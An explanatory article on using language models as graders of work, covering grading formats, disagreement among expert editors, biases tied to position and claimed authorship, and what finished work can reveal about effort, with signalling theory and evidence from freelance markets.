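# Can a language model judge the quality and effort of AI-generated work?

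## The proposal and how a model grades work

A model grader is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, used to score, classify or compare pieces of work. Researchers mostly call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". AI developers took it up in 2023 as a cheap way to compare chatbots, whose answers vary too much to mark against an answer key. AI can now write a presentable report, program or research paper in minutes, and the recipient can no longer tell from its appearance whether it is good or whether anyone put effort into it. A broader proposal is therefore to have a language model read the work and report on both its quality and the effort behind it.

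### Why polish stopped being evidence

Few readers have time to check every document line by line, so they rely on quicker cues. The business-school professor Ethan Mollick (2024) listed the usual ones in *What Can be Done in 59 Seconds*, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog. People take the number of words as a sign of effort, the quality of the words as a sign of intelligence, and freedom from errors as a sign of care. Mollick gives the example of a middle manager's weekly status report. Its contents may hardly matter, but the boss could once tell at a glance that the manager had talked to the staff and kept an eye on the project. Mollick then ran five office tasks at once in ordinary AI tools. In under a minute he had five reasonable drafts, including a thirteen-page slide deck and a market research summary of almost 1,000 words.

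Economists would call the old status report a signal, meaning something observable that indicates a hidden quality because it is easier to produce for those who have that quality. A letter of recommendation is also a signal. In *AI’s ability to write for us*, an extract from his book *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick (2024) points out that the long time a professor spends writing a good letter is much of its value, since it shows that the professor supports the student. An AI letter takes almost no effort, and he judges it better than most of the letters he receives, so a professor who still writes letters without AI may be doing the student a disservice.

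Barretto (2026) explains in *Most intellectual labour is proof of work* why organisations relied so heavily on such signals. "Proof of work" is a computing term for a result that is hard to produce and so shows that somebody did the work. A layman can see whether a builder took care over a house, but judging intellectual work usually takes an expert. The managers who must judge it are not experts in the subject, so they judge the document instead.

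*Simulacrum of Knowledge Work*, an essay that programmers shared in April 2026, made a similar case and drew a fair objection on the forum Hacker News. A commenter there, bensyverson, had seen plenty of human work that was accurate, well formatted and conceptually very poor. Another, manquer, replied that typos had always been a reason to reject a document, but their absence never showed that it was good. This seems right, and it means that readers have specifically lost a quick way to discard bad work, so they now have to read more documents properly.

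The largest body of data on the change comes from science. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online, often before peer review. To find papers written with a model's help, they compared the words in each abstract with those in older human abstracts and in rewrites by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word, and checked which preprints posted since 2023 had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Complex writing went with a better chance of publication in papers without signs of AI help, but with a worse chance in AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference showed the same pattern.

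These are correlations, and publication within eighteen months is a crude measure of quality. The detection method also misses authors who heavily edit a model's text, and weaker researchers may have used AI more. Even if they did, an editor who preferred the more elaborate of two AI-assisted papers would still, on average, have picked the worse one. The data stop before much stronger models arrived, so the pattern may be different today. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) reports a related change in a freelance market, where extra effort no longer went with a stronger application once applicants used the platform's AI-writing tool.

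In a *Harvard Business Review* passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues describe "workslop" as AI output so incomplete or unhelpful that it shifts effort from the person who made it to the person who receives it. In January 2026 the makers of tldraw, a whiteboard tool, began automatically closing code contributions from outsiders after a surge of entirely AI-generated ones. Royalty (2026), who recounts the case in *Legibility of Effort*, thinks the volume of spam is only part of the problem. When low-effort code was easy to spot, reviewing the rest was worth a maintainer's time.

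Royalty also treats effort as something readers want to know about for its own sake, because "someone spent time on this" suggests that a thing is worth engaging with. The forum LessWrong has made that preference a rule. An AI agent may post there only with a human who puts "substantial thought, effort and time" into the text and vouches for it. A grader that reported quality perfectly but not effort would therefore satisfy only half of the proposal.

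### From prompt to verdict

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and continues it. To turn a model into a grader, someone writes a prompt whose natural continuation is a verdict. The best-known examples are in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The paper's prompt for grading a single answer opens with an instruction to act as an impartial judge and consider the answer's helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model must give a short explanation, followed by a score from 1 to 10 in double square brackets. The prompt then includes the user's question and the answer to be graded, with labels marking where the answer starts and ends. Once the model has responded, an ordinary program finds the brackets and stores the number.

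A model produces its text from beginning to end, so its reasoning can affect the score only if it comes first. Otherwise, the reasoning can only justify a score the model has already given.

In the simplest set-up, the grader sees only its prompt. It can't see the author's drafts, working hours or source documents unless the person who built the check pastes them in or gives the grader tools to look them up. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) notes that builders differ a good deal in what they provide. More material does not always help much. In that paper's tests, almost all the benefit came from about a tenth of the source, the part nearest to the claims being checked.

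Because the criteria are written in plain language, the same model can grade both a legal memo and a sales call. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) lists this versatility as one attraction of AI assessment, along with savings in time and money. Another is consistency, since an employer can keep the model fixed and apply one standard to every worker.

### Forms of grading

A pointwise grader scores one piece of work alone. A pairwise grader sees two pieces and picks the better one, usually with a tie allowed. According to Zheng and colleagues, a pointwise grader may miss a subtle difference between two good answers, and its scores are likely to shift if the operator changes the model. Pairwise verdicts should be steadier, but they note that the method scales poorly. Comparing every pair among *n* works takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten works and 19,900 for two hundred.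 Graders can also show position bias, favouring a piece of work because of where it appears in the prompt. To counter this, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of runs, and counted a win only when the same answer won both times.

Either form can include a rubric or a reference answer. A rubric is a written list of criteria that the grader must apply. A reference answer is a solution believed to be correct, which the grader compares with the work. The table gives an invented example of each, in which a town council has asked for a memo on opening its library on Sundays, with an estimate of the staff cost.

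| Form | What the grader receives | A possible verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | One memo, and the instruction to rate it from 1 to 10 | "Clear and well organised, with a firm recommendation. 8." |
| Pairwise | Two memos, and the question which serves the council better | "Memo B, because it also considers longer Saturday hours." |
| With a rubric | One memo, and three yes-or-no criteria: shows how it reached the cost; cites visitor numbers; considers an alternative | "No, yes, yes. 2 out of 3." |
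| With a reference answer | One memo, and the correct staff cost of £18,720 a year | "The memo gives £14,400. Incorrect." |

The same memo could receive the 8, the 2 out of 3 and the "incorrect". Four staff working five hours at £18 an hour cost £360 a Sunday, or £18,720 over 52 Sundays, but the memo's total covers only 40. The grader with the reference answer only has to compare two figures, while the pointwise grader would have to think to redo the calculation and know how many Sundays the council had in mind.

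Reference answers can come from a person or from a model. Zheng and colleagues first asked the grader, in a single prompt, to solve a problem and then judge other solutions to it. The grader often repeated mistakes from the solutions it was judging. They then had it solve the problem in a separate step, before it saw the other solutions, and put its answer in the grading prompt as the reference. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of graders, includes one design in which the grader names the preferred response without having to explain its choice, and another in which it first writes its own reference answer.

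### Where graders are in use

Model grading was first applied to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Zheng and colleagues had noticed that multiple-choice scores did not distinguish a chatbot that users liked from the base model it was built on. Older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, were no help with open-ended questions, and human raters were slow and expensive. So the group wrote MT-Bench, 80 two-part questions in areas from travel writing to mathematics, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 grade the answers. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with one another. In June 2023, the same group's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (LMSYS, 2023) added GPT-4's pointwise scores to a public ranking of chatbots. Others had tried model grading before, but the MT-Bench study gave the method its name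 and made it standard.

The second large use of model grading is in training. *FairJudge* (2026) describes model grading as a practical method for both evaluation and "preference-based alignment", which means adjusting a model towards the kind of answer that people or graders prefer. For this training, developers often use a reward model, which is related to the model grader and scores each response separately.

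Screening finished work is closest to the proposal. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* cites an estimate that, within a year of ChatGPT's release, 17.5% of sentences in computer-science abstracts showed signs of language-model use. Human review has not kept pace, so teams increasingly have one model check another's output. For journals, Kusumegi and colleagues suggest "reviewer agents" that could flag inconsistent methods, verify claims and perhaps assess novelty. They leave open whether such agents would help editors look past a paper's surface or bring new problems. Mathijs de Vaan, one of those colleagues, says in the American Institute of Chemical Engineers article *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that the next step is to find out whether language models can pick out the better and more rigorous papers.

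### The proposal as an argument

For a grader's report to do the job that polish used to do, four things have to be true:

1. Finished work carries information about its quality and about the effort behind it.
2. A language model can read that information.
3. The grader's mistakes are sufficiently independent of the author's.
4. The reading stays valid once authors know of it.

The first premise concerns the work itself and would matter just as much to a human reader. It covers both faults like the missing Sundays, which a reader can find by doing the sum, and faults like a made-up visitor count, which may leave no trace in the text. "Effort" is also ambiguous. It can mean the effort spent, which is the time, labour or computation that went into the work, or the effort required, which is what a competent person would need to produce the same work. An author may spend a week on a memo that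 a colleague could have written in an hour. The professor's letter mattered because of the effort spent on it, so an estimate of the effort required would not replace it.

The second premise is that the model can grade well. A given model may be unable to detect a visible error in a proof. Good grading must be reliable, meaning that the same work gets the same verdict each time, and valid, meaning that the verdict measures what it is meant to measure. A grader that always gave longer memos higher marks would be reliable but not valid, because length does not establish quality.

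The third premise is needed because the author is now often a language model too, possibly the same one as the grader. Suppose that one memo in five contains a serious error, and that the grader misses one error in ten when the errors come from a wide mix of authors. If this author's errors are no harder for it to catch, 2% of all memos will contain a serious error and still pass. But if the grader is prone to the same misunderstandings as the author and misses six of the author's errors in ten, the share rises to 12%, even though the grader's miss rate on the wide mix of authors is still one in ten. The word "sufficiently" matters in this premise because how much overlap a reader can accept depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

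The fourth premise concerns time. The first three could hold for documents whose authors never expected a grader, and the fourth could still fail for later documents. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people or systems aim at it. An author with access to the grader, or to a similar model, can revise a memo until the score goes up, whether or not the memo gets any better.

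## What "quality" means when a model is asked to score it

The library memo could do well with one grader and fail with another because they were answering different questions. Nobody can test the first premise, about what finished work shows about its quality, without first choosing a definition of "quality."

### Four senses of the word

People use "quality" for at least four properties, and a single score from 1 to 10 mixes them together. Correctness means that the work's statements are true and its reasoning is sound, whoever reads it. Reader preference means that people like the work or choose it over an alternative. Fitness for purpose means that it does the job its user needed done. Craft means that specialists in that kind of work think it is well made.

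The memo with the missing Sundays reads well, and most of what it states is true, but a council that relied on it would budget £4,320 a year too little. A grader that averages its criteria will hide this, because marks of 9 for clarity, structure and recommendation and 1 for the costing average out at 7. The costing has to be right before the other marks count. A wrong founding date for the library would be just as false but would hardly matter, so a grader has to consider the purpose of the work to decide whether an error is fatal.

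*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on the written part of the exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Candidates must draft a judgment. The examiners said the best drafts could pass for professional work among non-experts, but they failed all three models, giving OpenAI's GPT-4.1 37 points out of 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and the Polish model Bielik 8. Another model graded the drafts and gave substantially different marks.

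In the reverse case, the answer is correct but doesn't address the question. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how to improve their marathon time and is told that running is good for the heart, mood and waistline. The answer is true and clear, but it doesn't help the person who asked. A grader can detect this only if it has the question as well as the answer. For longer work, that means telling it who wanted the work and why.

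Readers can also prefer prose that trained writers judge to be worse. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had graduates of leading American writing programmes and three AI models write short passages in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. When the AI had worked from ordinary prompts, the 28 readers with writing degrees strongly preferred the human prose: their odds of choosing the AI passage for writing quality were 0.13 times their odds of choosing the human one. For 516 college-educated general readers the figure was 1.82, a clear preference for the AI. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the expert readers also preferred the AI passages (1.87), so they were evidently reacting to the prose and had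 no fixed objection to machine writing.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) explains such conflicts by the features that different readers value. One group, mostly lay readers, prioritizes accessible and varied language. The same set of scores could therefore predict the general public's judgments very well and experts' judgments very badly. Members of the public also differ from one another. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) cites an analysis of 115 people who voted on chatbot answers. On average, a voter's own ranking of the chatbots correlated only 0.04 with the combined ranking, or 0.43 by a different method of calculation.

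### How professional editors judge "slop"

"Slop" is the popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from an AI, which is close to what many people want a grader to find. Shaib and colleagues made the most careful attempt so far to define it. They asked 19 people with backgrounds in writing, linguistics, philosophy, engineering and language technology what they meant by the word. Nine mentioned irrelevance, and seven each mentioned factual errors and repetition. The researchers used the answers to draw up seven faults under three headings: the usefulness of the information (density and relevance), its quality (factuality and bias) and the style (structure, coherence and tone).

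After a pilot, three copy-editors with 15 to 30 years' experience applied the scheme to news articles and short answers to search queries. Models had written the answers and many of the articles. Each editor first decided whether a text was slop, then highlighted and labelled the faulty passages. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers.

On the yes-or-no question they hardly agreed at all. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would give, was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For news alone it ran from −0.15 to 0.29. They were much better at pointing to the same passages. Depending on the pair, between 64% and 80% of what one editor highlighted overlapped with the other's highlights. Agreement on the individual faults depends heavily on the statistic:

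| Fault | What the editors were looking for | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Many words, little information | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Relevance | Material that does not serve the task | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Factuality | False, invented or misleading claims | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Bias | One-sided claims, or no point of view where one is needed | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | 0.13 | 0.15 |
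| Coherence | Poor organisation, hard to follow | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Tone | Unnatural, wordy or unsuitable language | 0.01 | 0.24 |

AC1 is an alternative to kappa that makes a smaller correction for chance agreement when a label is rare or very common. Suppose two editors each call 10 out of 100 articles inaccurate, and only 3 articles are on both lists. They agree on 86 articles, the 3 that both faulted and the 83 that neither did. Kappa is then 0.22 and AC1 is 0.83. Shaib and colleagues prefer AC1 here because their editors used the labels at very different rates. That is reasonable, but a high AC1 may mostly reflect articles that nobody faulted, so it doesn't establish that the editors would pick out the same bad ones. On factuality, the first two editors had a respectable kappa of 0.51, while the third editor's kappas with them were 0.01 and 0.02.

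The editors disagreed partly because some were stricter than others. The third marked 12.6 passages per news article, while the other two marked 5.9 and 3.7. Editors who differ in strictness may still rank articles in a similar order, so this kind of disagreement is less serious than it looks. The problems associated with a verdict of slop also varied with the purpose of the text. They were coherence, tone, density, relevance and bias in news, and factual errors and poor structure in the short answers.

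### What a grader can be right about

Shaib and colleagues then gave the editors' guide to three models. The editors had called about 34% of the texts slop. OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged 8%, its smaller reasoning model o3-mini 7% and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 3%. Kappa with the editors lay between −0.01 and 0.03, but this is weak evidence against the models because the editors hadn't agreed with one another. The stronger evidence is that the models flagged so few texts and highlighted the wrong passages. Even with five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 stayed below 0.2 on both precision (the share of flagged material that is really faulty) and recall (the share of faulty material that gets flagged). The overlap between editors was several times higher, though it was calculated slightly differently. Qwen-7B, a small model that the researchers trained for the task, reached about 0.3.

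GPT-5 seemed to do better when it looked for one fault at a time. It found a fault in 80% of the articles, and the editors found one in 82%. Its precision was 0.81 and its recall 0.83. But flagging 80% of the articles at random would give a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.80, so the result is no evidence that the model could tell which articles had faults. Shaib and colleagues interpret it as broad agreement about which articles contain slop.

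Newer models may well do better, but disagreement among experts limits any grader. If two editors disagree on 40% of articles, a grader can match only one of them on each of those, so its average agreement with the pair cannot exceed 80%. A grader can still be right about matters of fact, such as whether a quoted professor exists. It can also make checkable predictions about what a particular editor would decide or what share of editors would object. A verdict of "slop" alone, however, implies a consensus that these three editors did not have.

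Narrowing the criteria, the usual remedy, seems to restore agreement on some aspects of quality but not others. The AC1 figures for density, factuality, bias and coherence are all above 0.5, and *Science or Slop?* (2026) reports that narrowly defined patterns across a research paper, such as how its sections refer to one another, track human reviewers' ratings. But the editors still disagreed about relevance, structure and tone, and relevance is probably the fault a busy reader most wants to hear about.

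Narrow criteria also have to be combined if the reader wants one score. Roongta and colleagues measured four habits that anyone can count: overlong answers, repeated opening words, paragraphs of uniform length and stock constructions. They scored 18 models on 112 everyday writing tasks, then tried 500 random ways of weighting the four habits. None of the weightings preserved the full order of the models. People who agree on the counts can still disagree about how much each habit matters. Narrow criteria therefore seem most useful when the grader reports them separately and the reader decides what to do about each.

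### Picking out the rare bad piece

Most work that reaches a reader is acceptable, so judging quality often means finding the few pieces that are not. *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on summaries of news articles. Three developers of summarisation systems had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and the study treated a rating of 3 or below as poor. The table compares how well GPT-4 and paid crowdworkers found the poor summaries.

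| Criterion | Share rated poor | GPT-4 precision | GPT-4 recall | Crowd precision | Crowd recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 40.9% | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Consistency with the article | 9.6% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Fluency | 7.1% | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Relevance | 21.1% | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a grader that passed every summary for fluency would be right 92.9% of the time without finding any of the poor ones. At the rates in the table, GPT-4 would flag about 59 of 1,000 summaries for fluency. About 31 of those would be poor, and it would miss another 40 poor summaries. GPT-4 did worse than experts but far better than crowdworkers, the affordable alternative. Averaging the scores of three strong models improved the results only slightly. Because GPT-4 is now an old model, these figures are little guide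 to what current models would catch.

The study also bears on the argument for narrow criteria, because the models often failed to keep to them. Some marked a summary down for coherence because of its capitalisation, or because it contradicted the article. Claude criticised the consistency of some summaries for lacking a central theme, even though they matched the article. Li and colleagues conclude that asking for an overall judgement would probably work better than asking about fixed aspects. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, similarly reports that graders confuse presentation with substance and sometimes change the definition of the task. The developers' ratings in Li and colleagues' study were also flawed, as they had accepted some summaries with spelling mistakes that the models rightly flagged.

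### Interpretation and fiction

Some work cannot have an answer key. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models read 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers and write one sentence per excerpt on what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded all the sentences, and trained people rated 60 of them. One person's ratings were only moderately reliable, at about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the average of three people's ratings reached 0.74 to 0.78. When raters disagree, their average is therefore a better target for a grader than any one person's rating.

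The model grader gave 59 of the 60 sentences full marks for coherence, which made that score useless for telling them apart. Its marks for faithfulness varied more, but it favored literal wording. When an interviewer said "oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. The human raters gave this 4.89 out of 5. The grader gave it 2 because the sentence added information the speaker had not stated, although the model had been told to convey what the speaker meant rather than repeat the words. The grader was using Amazon's stock definition of faithfulness, while the human raters had a rubric written for interpretation. Both placed the same two models at the bottom. Han and colleagues sensibly recommend using such scores to rule out weak models and having people choose among the better ones.

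*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports a similar pattern in fiction. It compares people's and a model's ratings of 100 human and 100 AI short stories on eleven dimensions. People saw little difference between the two groups. The model gave every AI story a perfect 5 on six dimensions, including originality and creativity. On the human stories, its scores for surprise had almost no relation to people's (a rank correlation of 0.01). The strongest correlation was 0.31, for elaboration, the dimension closest to length and detail, which are easy to see on the page.

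Models can respond to more than the surface of a text. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) took five passages by well-known writers and damaged them in controlled ways. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, lowered its score by 5.6 points out of 10 when all the damage was applied at once. Breaking up the structure lowered the score by 2.8 points and flattening the voice by 2.3. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered it by only 0.4, even though the model had praised vocabulary in its reasoning, so its explanation was a poor guide to what had changed the score. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) adds that a grader may match different audiences on different criteria. Its model grader's scores for novelty were associated with the preferences of both experts and the crowd, while its scores for "pragmaticality", roughly whether an expression suits its context, were associated only with the crowd's.

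### When only the claimed author changes

In *Next-Generation Large Language Models Still Aren't Beating "The Gap"*, a novelist reports giving Google's Gemini 3 their own 450,000-word novel and asking for a score from 0 to 100, where 40 stood for commercial fiction and 80 for an award winner. The model gave it 87. When the writer added one sentence saying that the publisher had rejected the author's other work 14 times, the score fell to 35. The model justified both scores fluently and found real weaknesses each time. This was an informal trial with one run per condition, so some of the 52-point drop could be ordinary variation between runs.

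*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) supports this with a controlled experiment. It used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a competing version of each. People and 13 models chose the version that better matched the style. The models chose the AI version 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% when they were swapped, a shift of 34.3 percentage points. For 556 people the shift was 13.7 points. One exercise forbids the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them, which anyone could have checked by counting. The models picked that attempt in 11 of 38 runs when it was labeled as AI-written and in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as human-written. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that scores also shift when work is labeled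 as the grader's own or another's.

These results suggest that, at minimum, changing the author named in the prompt should not change a work's score by more than the score varies between repeated runs. This requirement is easy to test because it needs no correct answers or experts. Meeting it is far from sufficient, though, since a grader that gave every work a 5 would pass.

An author's record can be evidence. If a memo cites a visitor count that nobody can check, it is reasonable to trust a careful author more than a careless one. The council therefore has good reason to consider who wrote the memo, but that doesn't justify factoring the name into the quality score, because a council that already knows the author would then count the author's reputation twice. Where the text alone answers the question, as with the forbidden letter, the name should not count at all.

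Leaving the author's name out of the prompt is a weaker safeguard when the writer is famous. In Moëll's test of 30 published texts, DeepSeek R1 named the author or the work in six of its reasoning traces before giving a score, without having been told who wrote them.

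## What a finished piece of work can show about effort

The proposal's first premise covers effort as well as quality. A reader can often test quality by redoing a calculation or looking up a quoted professor. But effort is about how the work was made, and it may leave no trace in the text.

### What people mean by effort

The council that asked for a memo on Sunday opening might want to know how much effort the author spent on it and how much effort it required. It might also want to know about the appearance of effort, which is whatever makes a reader think that someone worked hard, such as great length, footnotes or charts. Or it might want to know about care, meaning attention to getting the memo right, for instance by ringing the library to confirm the visitor numbers.

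The time spent on a piece of work doesn't always reflect the care taken over it. A two-minute call to a library may show more care than an afternoon spent on charts. In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the writer Gwern asks for both care and time from people who post a model's answers on a forum. They should check that the references exist and support the text, and fix any errors. They should also never post a comment that took them much less effort to write than it will take others to read. A person can meet one of these demands without the other, since someone who knows the subject may check a paragraph properly in a minute, while someone who doesn't may spend an hour on it and miss the mistake.

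Finished work shows carelessness more clearly than it shows care. If a memo cites a report that does not exist, almost certainly nobody checked that reference. If all ten references are genuine, someone may have checked them, or a good model may have got them right the first time. A grader that can look things up can therefore detect carelessness, but it can't confirm that the work was done carefully.

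### Two identical reports

Suppose a council receives two reports on its libraries that match word for word. A consultant spent three weeks on one, visiting branches and interviewing staff. Someone produced the other in forty seconds with a one-line chatbot prompt. The coincidence is far-fetched, but it isolates what the text contributes. A grader that sees only the text has the same input both times, so it must score both reports alike, apart from any random variation that would also occur if it scored the consultant's report twice. A stronger model would not help, because the texts are identical.

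The grader can still estimate the average effort behind texts like this one, but that average depends on who writes them and with what tools. If nine in ten reports of this kind took 120 hours and the rest took almost none, the average is 108 hours. If only one in ten took 120 hours, the average for the same text is 12 hours, which is wrong for every individual report. A grader trained mostly on older documents may also be estimating the average for an earlier population of authors.

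Real documents are rarely identical. The consultant's report would probably include details the chatbot couldn't have known, such as a librarian's complaint about the heating at one branch. But a chatbot could make up such a complaint, so it is good evidence of effort only if the council can confirm it.

### Why costly signals used to work

Readers long relied on estimates of this kind. In a 1973 model of the job market, the economist Michael Spence explained how such estimates can work. Employers cannot observe an applicant's ability, but they can observe something that takes effort to produce, such as a degree. The degree reveals ability if only the more able applicants find the effort worthwhile.

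In the podcast interview *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill told Benzell and Fradkin that a signal must be harder for some kinds of people to produce than for others, not just hard for everyone. Their running example is a tribe that requires its members to kill a lion. The dead lion may be useless, but killing it is easier for tough people, so it shows who is tough. Once the tribe has guns, anyone can kill a lion, so doing it no longer shows toughness.

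The same reasoning applies to a job application. Suppose that tailoring a letter to the advertisement raises an applicant's expected earnings by $10. Tailoring takes a careful worker time worth $6 and a careless one time worth $15, because the careless worker has to reread the advertisement properly. Only careful workers will tailor their letters, so the employer can identify them without having seen them work. If software reduces the time to $1 worth for everyone, all applicants will tailor their letters.

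Real signals are noisier, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount that an employer can learn from one. Take 200 applicants, half of them careful. If 80% of the careful and 20% of the careless tailor their letters, the employer receives 80 tailored letters from careful people and 20 from careless people. A tailored letter therefore raises the chance that its sender is careful from 50% to 80%. Now suppose that an AI tool raises the two rates to 95% and 90%. The calculation becomes

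P(careful | tailored) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

A tailored letter now raises the chance that the applicant is careful by only one percentage point, to 51%. An untailored letter is still a bad sign, since only a third of the people who send one are careful, but just 15 of the 200 letters are now untailored. Even a grader that recognised tailoring perfectly could not improve on the 51%, because the letters no longer contain the information needed to tell careful applicants from careless ones.

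### A freelance market before and after AI

In *Making Talk Cheap*, the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert measured a change of this kind on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short jobs by naming a price and writing a brief proposal. They studied about 2.7 million applications to 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and in April 2023 the platform added its own AI tool, which wrote a proposal at the click of a button. Employers could not see which applicants had used the tool.

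Galdin and Silbert measured the signal and the effort separately. To measure the signal, they had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, read each proposal alongside the job post and score it 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine criteria. Five criteria concerned tailoring, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the details and understood the goal of the task. The other four covered skills, experience, English and tone. Tailoring counted double, and a proposal that was almost entirely a copy of another by the same worker scored zero on tailoring. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

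The researchers used click records to measure effort as the time from a worker's first click on the job post to the submission of the proposal. This measure is rough because a worker may have the page open without reading it, and about 30% of applications had no usable time. Before ChatGPT, the average was a minute and a half. The table compares jobs posted in that period with jobs posted after 26 March 2024.

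| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 overall; 11.9 with the platform's AI tool |
| Change in score when the same worker took twice as long | +0.43 | +0.35 without the tool; −0.24 with it |
| Cut in price that helped a worker as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $26 | $15 |
| Change in a hired worker's chance of finishing with five stars, for a score one standard deviation higher | +5 percentage points | About 0 |
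| Change in the same chance, for twice the time spent | +3.5 percentage points | +3.2 percentage points |

Before ChatGPT, as signalling theory predicts, workers who took longer wrote more tailored proposals, employers favoured those proposals, and workers with higher tailoring scores were more likely to do the job well once hired. When Galdin and Silbert controlled for time spent, the link between score and job completion shrank by about two-fifths, so employers seem to have valued tailoring partly because it indicated effort. After ChatGPT, time spent predicted who would do the job well almost as strongly as before, but the score no longer did. Effort still mattered to employers, but they could no longer infer it from the proposal.

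The proposals' scores were more spread out than before, so a grader could still have ranked them. But Llama 4 Maverick scored only the signal. Galdin and Silbert measured effort from clicks, and without that data they could not have seen that, among proposals written with the platform's tool, higher scores now went with less time spent.

Even before ChatGPT, the score was a weak guide to any one worker's effort. Time spent accounted for only about 13% of the variation in scores. The crude measurement of time may explain some of that weakness, but an employer who treated a high score as proof of effort would often have been wrong in 2021 too.

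In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the launch of the same tool without using a model grader. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post, in more than 5 million letters for web programming and internet marketing jobs. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, which gave the researchers a comparison group. Using the tool raised tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) fell by 52%.

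It fell for letters written without the tool as well. A worker who still tailored every letter by hand lost much of the benefit, because employers could not tell those letters from the automatic ones. Employers instead relied more on workers' past records on the platform, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. That is sensible, but it makes it harder for a good newcomer to get a first job.

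How much harm this did is less clear. Galdin and Silbert simulated the pre-ChatGPT market without any written signal. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion in the five months after the launch, but they regard this result as preliminary. The findings are compatible because removing the signal in the simulation mostly changes who gets the jobs and lowers the overall hiring rate by only 1.5%.

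Cui and colleagues also had data on how long workers spent editing the tool's drafts. Most workers sent the drafts with little or no change. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer editing, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a difference equal to about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted letters. This may be because workers took more trouble over the jobs that suited them best. But if the editing itself helped, it probably did so in ways that tailoring scores did not capture. In Galdin and Silbert's data, AI-written proposals that workers spent more time on had lower tailoring scores, so a grader that treated tailoring as a sign of effort would have given lower marks to the people who made the most effort.

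### When AI leaves a signal informative

A signal can remain informative when people use AI. In Cowgill's paper with Natalia Berg-Wright and Pablo Hernandez-Lagos, which shares its title with the podcast episode, the outcome depends on one quantity, the covariance between people's skill without AI and how much AI improves their application. That is, it depends on whether skilled people gain more from AI or less.

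Suppose skilled applicants' pitches earn 7 out of 10 and unskilled applicants' pitches earn 4. If AI adds 1 point for the skilled and 4 for the unskilled, both groups score 8 and the employer can't tell them apart by score. If AI instead adds 3 points for the skilled and 1 for the unskilled, the scores are 10 and 5, so the gap grows from 3 points to 5 and the employer should ask every applicant to use AI. Cowgill gives the example of an image generator, which may separate artists from amateurs better than unaided drawing would, because a trained artist knows how to describe the picture they want. He also suggests proving theorems, but admits that models may now be good enough to do this for anyone.

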